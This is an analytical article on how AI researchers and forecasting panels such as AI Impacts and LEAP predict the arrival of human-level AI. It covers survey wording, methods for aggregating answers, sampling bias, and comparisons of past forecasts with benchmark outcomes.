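An earlier poll shows why it matters who is invited. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of several groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 people who answered were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on general AI probably expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the AGI groups did give the earliest dates.

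AI Impacts instead invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading AI venues, so the organizers can't favor people who share their views. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The change seems to have made little difference, because the NeurIPS and ICML researchers answered much as the whole group did.

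AI Impacts tries to get a wide range of people to respond to its survey, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about AI's dangers would have no special reason to accept or decline. Respondents got $50 for about 15 minutes, and those who didn't reply got many reminders. Before the survey, AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while answering, to find out how they understood the questions.

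Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question about human-level AI, and 774 answered the similar one about occupations. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, and a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

### What the main question asks

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

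"Every task" means a share of 100%, which is the same however the tasks are weighted, so the question avoids the argument about hours and wages. But the answer depends entirely on the last few tasks. If an AI were ahead on 99.9% of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, it would still be behind on about 19, and HLMI would not have arrived.

The rest of the definition adds a cost requirement, so a machine that diagnoses patients better than a doctor but at twice the cost doesn't qualify. It doesn't require machines to be in use, so one that could replace a surgeon qualifies even if the law forbids anyone to use it. The definition doesn't specify whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones.

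In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, thezvi calls HLMI a very high bar and points out that it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks. The HLMI date is therefore the wrong one to quote for claims about "most tasks" or "any office work", which should both come earlier. The survey doesn't ask when AI will outperform humans on 50% or 90% of tasks, but it does ask about 39 specific tasks. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and gave HLMI an even chance within 24 years. The 39 tasks aren't a representative sample of human work, so this gap is only weak evidence of how long the last few tasks might take.

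However, respondents may not take "every" literally. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that asked about "every or almost every task". Its date for a 50% chance was 2060, the same as in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, even though dropping the hardest tasks should make the date earlier. This is weak evidence, because the two surveys reached different people in different years.

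### From answers to a date

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the number of years, and the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers about HLMI from 2023:

| Wording | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
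|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

Respondents who were asked for years put an even chance 20 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 40 years away. After AI Impacts processed the answers, the estimates were 17 years (2040) and 34 years (2057). Asking for probabilities at given years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It isn't clear why, though a question that mentions 40 years may make a long wait seem normal. Neither wording is obviously more trustworthy, so AI Impacts combines the results from both.

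To do this, it first fits a curve, F(t), to each person's three answers. F(t) is that person's probability that HLMI will be feasible within t years. The curve is a gamma distribution, which is a standard choice for waiting times but has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three answers. In one of the worst fits Adamczewski found, a respondent gave a 90% chance of HLMI within 150 years, and the fitted probability was 99.98%.

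AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year:

average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A few extreme answers would dominate a simple average of the dates themselves. If three respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively, the mean date would be 2073 and the median 2040. In the real answers from 2023, the mean number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, compared with a median of 20, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

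Averaging probabilities avoids this because nobody's probability can be below zero or above 100%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the three people thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2026 on, provided it hasn't arrived already. Their probabilities are then:

| By the year | Person A (2030) | Person B (2040) | Person C (2150) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 18% | 2% | 23% | 18% |
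| 2040 | 91% | 50% | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 100% | 81% | 17% | 66% | 81% |
| 2100 | 100% | 97% | 34% | 77% | 97% |

The mean and the median both give a 50% chance by 2040, but they differ at other dates. The mean is higher than the median before 2040 because of person A's forecast, and lower afterward because of person C's. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey's real answers. The choice between mean and median therefore matters most for questions such as when AI will be 80% or 90% likely to have arrived.

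### Tasks against occupations

The other question is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. This too is about feasibility. Here are the dates for a 50% chance in each round:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
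| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site that covered the results when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio gives the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059 instead of 2060. Fewer researchers responded in the last round, although AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

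The HLMI date moved by a year at most between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the space of about 14 months that included ChatGPT's launch. This shift is more trustworthy than the dates themselves because AI Impacts used the same wordings each time, so the effects of wording should largely cancel out. However, when *Forecasting AI Progress* put the question again to some of the 2016 respondents, their combined date moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was small, so the change could be due to chance.

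The gap between HLMI and FAOL is hard to defend. An occupation is a collection of tasks, and coordinating those tasks is itself a task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, no occupation should still need people. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet the latest dates imply a 56-year period in which machines might well do every task in a surgeon's job better than a surgeon but could not do the job as a whole.

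Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. They point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption could make HLMI seem closer, but it would explain a gap of more than half a century only if researchers thought a very long interruption was quite likely.

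The other difference seems more promising. Before answering about FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. These questions could have made them think hard about the most difficult cases, while people asked about "every task" may picture an ordinary one. If so, the FAOL answers are closer to a forecast for a literal 100%, and the HLMI answers to one for nearly all tasks.

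Alternatively, respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and thought of laws, unions and customers who prefer people. Those obstacles come to mind more easily for a job than for a task. *AI Impacts Survey* notes that if both dates are right, AI would be doing AI research better than people for much of the time between them. It is hard to see why such systems would need generations to master the remaining occupations.

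A third method supports the earlier date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that the survey also asks about recent progress in AI so that the organizers can extrapolate from it. Respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field has covered since they joined it. If someone has worked in a field for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents said progress had accelerated, which would shorten the projection. But the projection is for a typical field, and the last field to reach human level would take longer.

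### A reanalysis of the 2023 answers

Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight. He also replaced the mean with the median, and the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's answers. The results differ a lot from those of the original method:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
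|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling moved the 50% date to 2073, between the two original dates. Using the median had the largest effect at the ends of the probability range. The pooled date for an 80% chance, 2103, is earlier than the original date for either question, because the median doesn't depend on how doubtful the most doubtful respondents are. Under the original method, their answers keep the FAOL average below 80% for another eight centuries. The flexible curves hardly changed the combined result, even though they fit some individuals' answers much better.

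If the two questions are about the same event, pooling averages out the effect of their wording, but if they are about different events, the pooled date of 2073 is a forecast for neither. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the median, but also argues for pooling on practical grounds. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL, so readers who see a single date are seeing the earlier one. A pooled date would at least reflect the answers to both questions. Where there is room for two dates, it seems better to give both, since the gap between them is one of the survey's most important findings.

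A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled answers ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Many respondents were nearly certain that FAOL would happen by 2080 or 2100, and many others were nearly certain that it wouldn't, so an average near 50% describes few of them. The narrow band around the average in the published charts is the margin of error for that average, which would shrink with a larger sample however much respondents disagreed. Adamczewski recommends reporting the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance instead of the 50% date alone.

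### Low response and missing laboratories

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses (10%), then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently.

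Grace replies that such rates are normal. The expected rate for mailing lists of this size is about 10%, according to a 2003 analysis of online surveys, and another large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate. But a normal response rate doesn't make the respondents representative. If the 10% who answered in 2024 gave HLMI an average 50% chance of arriving by 2042, and the other 90% would have given it 40%, the average for everyone would be 41%.

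Her other replies are more convincing. Most people couldn't tell from the invitation that the survey would cover AI's dangers, and 95% of those who started it in 2023 finished it, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had hardly thought about those effects gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as everyone else.

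That last check is about catastrophe and doesn't show whether the forecast dates are biased. The clearest evidence of bias in the dates is that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner than others did. Correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier, though probably not by much.

The survey also reaches few people at the companies that build the most advanced models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. Their staff can use unreleased models that nobody outside has seen, so they may be better judges of the next year or two. They also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress. Including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but not obviously more accurate.

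### Forecasting skill and old answers

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often forecast badly, even in their own subjects, and that AI researchers' answers vary so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI solved such a problem within three years of the survey.

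One defense is that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good. This works when errors are independent, so that guesses that are too early offset guesses that are too late. It doesn't help with errors that everyone shares. If asking about fixed years pushes all respondents toward later dates, inviting another 20,000 people will make the average more precise but won't remove the bias.

Grace defends the surveys more modestly, arguing that governments deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up are already relying on a guess about the future. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of decision-makers. She advises treating the dates as rough estimates and a reason to study the question more carefully. That seems right, so little should rest on the difference between, say, 2042 and 2047.

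The latest answers are also two years old. The respondents had not seen the models that nearly matched professionals on GDPval or proved famous conjectures. The forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. At that pace it would now be about 2033, but the pace has varied too much to rely on this estimate.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a newer survey of 103 AI researchers, which the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The survey used a looser definition, counting as AGI any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The definition leaves out physical work and cost, and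 doesn't require AI to be better than people at anything. Only 5.9% thought that systems far better than the best experts across many intellectual fields already existed.

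## Asking a forecasting panel when a threshold will be passed

AI Impacts surveys mostly different people in each round, so when the forecast dates move, it is hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered. A panel avoids this problem because the same people answer each time. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years.

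### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions. The four groups of experts gave similar answers, so economists weren't noticeably more skeptical than people from the AI industry. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less on most questions.

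Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and superforecasters spent 90. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the institute also offers prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast probability − outcome)²

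A forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between their forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. This incentive to report honestly is probably weak for a question that may take decades to resolve.

Only 280 of the 4,013 people on LEAP's sampling lists took part, or 7%. Others joined after a participant recommended them. Of the experts who responded to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those on the original invitation list. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues reweighted these groups to match the list, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for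 differences that nobody measured. For example, people who find AI exciting may have been more willing to join.

LEAP showed the benefit of repeating questions in spring 2026, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover only people who answered both times, so the increases must come from people changing their minds.

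### The AGI question of spring 2026

The same survey included a question about a threshold that LEAP calls AGI. To pass it, a commercially available AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that these professionals do. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

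AI is compared with a professional performing at the 2025 level, so the standard won't rise as people learn to work with better AI. The cost limit is generous, since an AI could cost $450 for work that takes a $90-an-hour lawyer one hour. Few employers would replace the lawyer at that price, so the threshold is mainly about capability. The published definition doesn't include rules for weighting the tasks within an occupation or for deciding who performed better.

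The most demanding word in the definition is "every". If s₁, s₂, …, s_k are the AI's shares of tasks in the k occupations, the requirement is

smallest of (s₁, s₂, …, s_k) ≥ 90%

The AI's weakest occupation therefore decides the result. If there are 100 occupations of equal size, an AI with a share of 99% in 99 of them and 85% in the last fails, despite an overall share of 98.9%. An AI with a share of exactly 90% in all 100 passes, even though it loses on about nine times as many tasks.

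The threshold also gets harder to pass as the list of occupations gets longer. If an AI had a 99% chance of reaching 90% in each of 200 occupations by a given year, and the occupations were independent, its chance of reaching 90% in all of them would be 13%. Progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others, so the real chance would be higher, but it couldn't exceed the chance for the least likely occupation. That occupation might be one that depends heavily on trust or negotiation.

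A footnote to the institute's summary gives a different definition: an AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This replaces the 90th percentile with the best human and drops the requirement about every occupation. Comparing the AI with the best human could by itself greatly lower the share of tasks on which the AI is ahead, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

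The longer definition seems more likely to be the one panelists received, because it has specific criteria. Anyone who quotes the dates should still check the full question rather than the summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly argues that the institute's blog post on an earlier LEAP survey lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment is the company that maintains the list of superforecasters.

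### Conditional and unconditional dates

LEAP first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such an AI exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. LEAP then asked what year this will happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

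The institute's heading for these results gives a median forecast of AGI "by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean an even chance by then. But the 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100. The unconditional probability is

P(by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation works for the other dates:

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
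|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An unconditional chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between those years. For superforecasters, the unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%.

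These figures are approximate because each is the product of the medians of two separate answers. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that the threshold will be passed before 2100. Assuming it is, they give chances of 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order, that it will be passed in 2050 or earlier. The product of the medians is 40%, but the median of the experts' own products could be 30%, 40% or 48%, depending on who gave which answer. The institute could calculate the exact figures from the individual responses.

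### The panel as judge

No existing test could establish whether an AI meets LEAP's definition, so the panel's own later opinion will decide the question. An earlier forecasting tournament, the XPT, relied on the judgment of one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, and about 74% by 2100. Another option, in *Long list of AI questions*, is a "resolution council" that makes its best estimate. A panel majority depends less on any one person's views than the XPT's approach does.

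When people judge the outcome, each forecast combines a belief about AI with a belief about the judges. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal gives the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. The forecaster also thinks the judges would be 90% likely to call progress rapid if it were rapid, and 20% likely if it weren't. The chance that the judges call progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

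The institute made an error of this kind in November 2025. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a percentage of votes isn't a probability. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

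Even a perfectly rational forecaster's answer would depend on the scoring rule. Suppose the question is what share of panelists will choose "rapid", and that share would be 90% if progress were rapid and 20% if it weren't. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36% under a squared-error penalty but 20% under an absolute-error penalty.

The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic raised the problem. It defended asking about the panel's votes on the grounds that it can score the result and that it trusts the group's judgment more than any individual's. It also pointed out that the mistake didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that this was only one of 18 questions. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% can't be turned into a probability. titotal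 recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel that the institute can score.

A commenter on titotal's post also objects that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose among three scenarios, and reading that this was the slow one may have made them more optimistic.

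The 2026 question is better worded because it is about the probability of a definite event, agreement by more than half of the panel. The date of that agreement could still differ from the date when the AI first exists. The panel might need several years to agree, or future members might apply the definition more loosely than current members would.

### Asking for the percentage itself

A survey can also ask forecasters directly for the share of tasks. In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees of three AI conferences what percentage of the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be done by AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports median answers of 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. Respondents also estimated when AI systems would collectively do 50%, 90% and 99% of those tasks at least as well as a typical person. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance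 of reaching these levels within 10, 25 and 50 years, or by 2028, 2043 and 2068.

The two sets of answers don't quite agree. A share that rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten would pass 50% after seven and a half years, but respondents gave ten. Together, though, the answers show how long respondents expect the last tasks to take, which a single date can't. If the odds kept growing at the rate implied by the first three percentages, the share would reach 90% after about 21 years and 99% after about 35. Respondents gave 25 and 50 years, so they expected the hardest tasks to take longer than that trend suggests.

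The forecasts of 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028 are almost impossible to score because nobody has measured the share of tasks that respondents were estimating. The definition covers "all unique tasks" but gives them no weights. Respondents at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two mainstream conferences.

The published summary of *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) gives a one-in-ten chance that AI will "outperform" humans at 90% of tasks within the decade, but the survey also counted AI that only matched a typical person.

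A panel in 2020 and 2021 answered a narrower version of the question, about what percentage of the time people spend on a given household task could be automated. The commenter on titotal's post cites its ten-year forecast of 47% for dishwashing. Counting time makes the weights explicit, but the forecast could still mean either that a robot would do about half the work in every kitchen or that it would do all the work in about half of them.

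LEAP's questions about measurable percentages are easier to interpret and score. The median expert's middle estimate was that people will use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 25% chance of 9% or less and a 25% chance of more than 28%. The question measures use rather than capability, but the same format would suit the share of tasks on which AI exceeds human performance.

### Discussion and tested forecasters

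The Delphi method gives experts a chance to correct answers based on a misunderstood question or a missing fact, which one-off surveys usually don't. Experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts on AI risk. A second round might have exposed the confusion over LEAP's 2025 question, because some panelists would have given reasons about AI and others about the vote.

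Agreement after discussion may come from better information, or from people moving toward the majority. Agreement also can't remove each person's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance in LEAP forecasts, and individual experts' uncertainty for the other 49%. If discussion eliminated the disagreement but left individual uncertainty unchanged, the total standard deviation would fall by only 30%.

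Another method is to test forecasters and give more weight to those who do well. Suppose three experts give chances of 20%, 40% and 80%, for an average of 47%. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% based on their test results, the average becomes 38%.

The test needs many questions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee included four, one of them on whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. If one forecaster is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%, the weaker one has about a 40% chance of scoring at least as well on four independent questions. With 40 questions, the chance falls to about 3%. LEAP will eventually have enough resolved questions for this test, and the institute plans to study how short-term accuracy relates to long-term forecasts.

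Forecasters who are accurate in one field may not be accurate in another. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on geopolitics, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. The same caution applies to AI systems that make forecasts, which now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. These systems can forecast often and cheaply, but nobody has yet been able to check their accuracy over several decades.

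### How much definitions explain

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, concludes that definitions account for some, but not all, of the disagreement about dates. Some forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, while others are about when people will deploy it or when it will transform society. But even people with similar training in the same organization often disagree when they use the same definition and data.

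The review describes AI Impacts' full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, but AI Impacts asked only whether machines could do the work. A reader of the review could therefore wrongly conclude that forecasters gave full automation a later date than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because they expected slow adoption.

| Question | Tasks AI must do | Human comparator | Cost limit | Even chance by |
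|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | Typical person | None | 2043 |
| AI Impacts' HLMI, December 2024 | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | 2042 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | About 2057 |

Definitions probably don't explain most of the difference between LEAP's date and the one for HLMI. LEAP leaves out physical work, allows exceptions and has a looser cost limit, which should all make its date earlier. Yet its date is about 15 years later, even though its panelists had seen more than a year of further progress. LEAP's higher standard of comparison and its requirement of a panel majority push the date back, but they seem unlikely to outweigh everything else. Its detailed criteria may also make people think harder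 about the most difficult occupations, as the questions about surgeons and truck drivers may have done in the AI Impacts survey.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates instead of one estimate. LEAP's implied 20% chance by 2039 may be more useful for this than its median.

### A model question

A better question would replace the panel's opinion with a test that someone commits to running. For example:

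*By the end of 2030, will any single AI system on public sale outperform working professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in a frozen sample?*

The terms would be:

- Tasks: 400 tasks that a person can finish on a computer, drawn at random from O*NET 30.2. An occupation's chance of selection depends on its employment, and a task's chance within the occupation depends on its importance score. The testers write a concrete version of each task before the forecasts begin, keep it private, and never split, replace or remove it.
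- Comparator: five professionals with at least five years' experience, who do each task in 2027 without AI. They have their usual tools, enough time and normal pay.
- Win condition: graders who don't know which work is the AI's compare it with each professional's. The AI wins the task if it wins more than half of the comparisons, with each tie counting as half a win.
- Cost: running the AI on a task, including failed attempts, costs no more than the median professional's pay for it.
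- Date: the AI is on sale by December 31, 2030, and the testers publish the result within six months.
- Judge: an independent testing organization, named in advance along with a successor. If neither runs the test, the question is void.

Forecasters would give an unconditional probability, then do the same for 2035 and 2040. They would also give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates of the share of tasks at each date, so that the survey would be useful both to readers interested in "most tasks" and to those interested in "nearly all".

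If the tasks took seven hours on average and professionals cost $50 an hour, a human baseline of five attempts at each of 400 tasks would cost $700,000 before grading. The result would also depend slightly on which tasks were sampled. An AI that would beat the human baseline on 91% of all such tasks would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 90% on the sample.

Testing LEAP's definition this way would cost far more, because a sample of 400 tasks includes only a few from each occupation. Measuring a share near 90% to within six percentage points takes about 100 tasks in each occupation, so 200 occupations would need 20,000 tasks, and the baseline would cost $35 million.

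## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

In AI forecasts that had come due by late 2026, most forecasters underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, while company leaders often named dates that were too early.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, works for any yes-or-no question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. AI did so in 2026, so the score is

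(0.07 − 1)² = 0.86

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

One bad score doesn't prove that a 7% forecast was unreasonable, because seven in every 100 events with that probability should happen. A forecaster who always says 7%, and is right about the odds, will have an average score of 0.065 over many questions.

For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters often give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Over many questions, about 80% of these ranges should contain the outcome. If only half do, the forecasters were overconfident. The width matters too, since a range from 0 to 100% always contains the score but is useless.

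### The LEAP panel's near-term forecasts

Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, but still underestimated the test scores. Here are four of the panel's questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most panelists expected less) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey |
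| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (typical forecast) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the furthest off. Todd expected a score of 97% in 2030, but AI nearly reached it more than three years early.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd puts the best score at the end of that year at 53%. However, a commenter on the institute's post points out that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved one. GPT-5.2 reached the forecast score by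 solving four more.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a starting point of 1.5 hours in April 2026 for their forecasts of METR's time horizon. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implied a doubling about every seven months, but the trends measured since then imply a doubling about every four. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track in October.

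The forecast for AI use was much closer. The Federal Reserve economists' figure for early 2026, 5.2% of work hours, is closer still.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, since both roughly double the odds.

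### The 2022 tournament

The XPT, the forecasting tournament that relied on Nick Bostrom's judgment for its AGI question, gives a longer view. Its 169 participants made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
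|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tons and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

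Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Forecasts of a measured quantity should therefore start from the trend and depart from it only for a good reason.

### Researchers and the famous open problem

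AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do this within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. For proving theorems good enough for top journals, the wait was 22 years. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the forecast date for solving a famous problem was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after that survey.

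The error is slightly larger than those dates suggest, because the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. A problem that AI solved in September 2026 was therefore already feasible by about September 2025.

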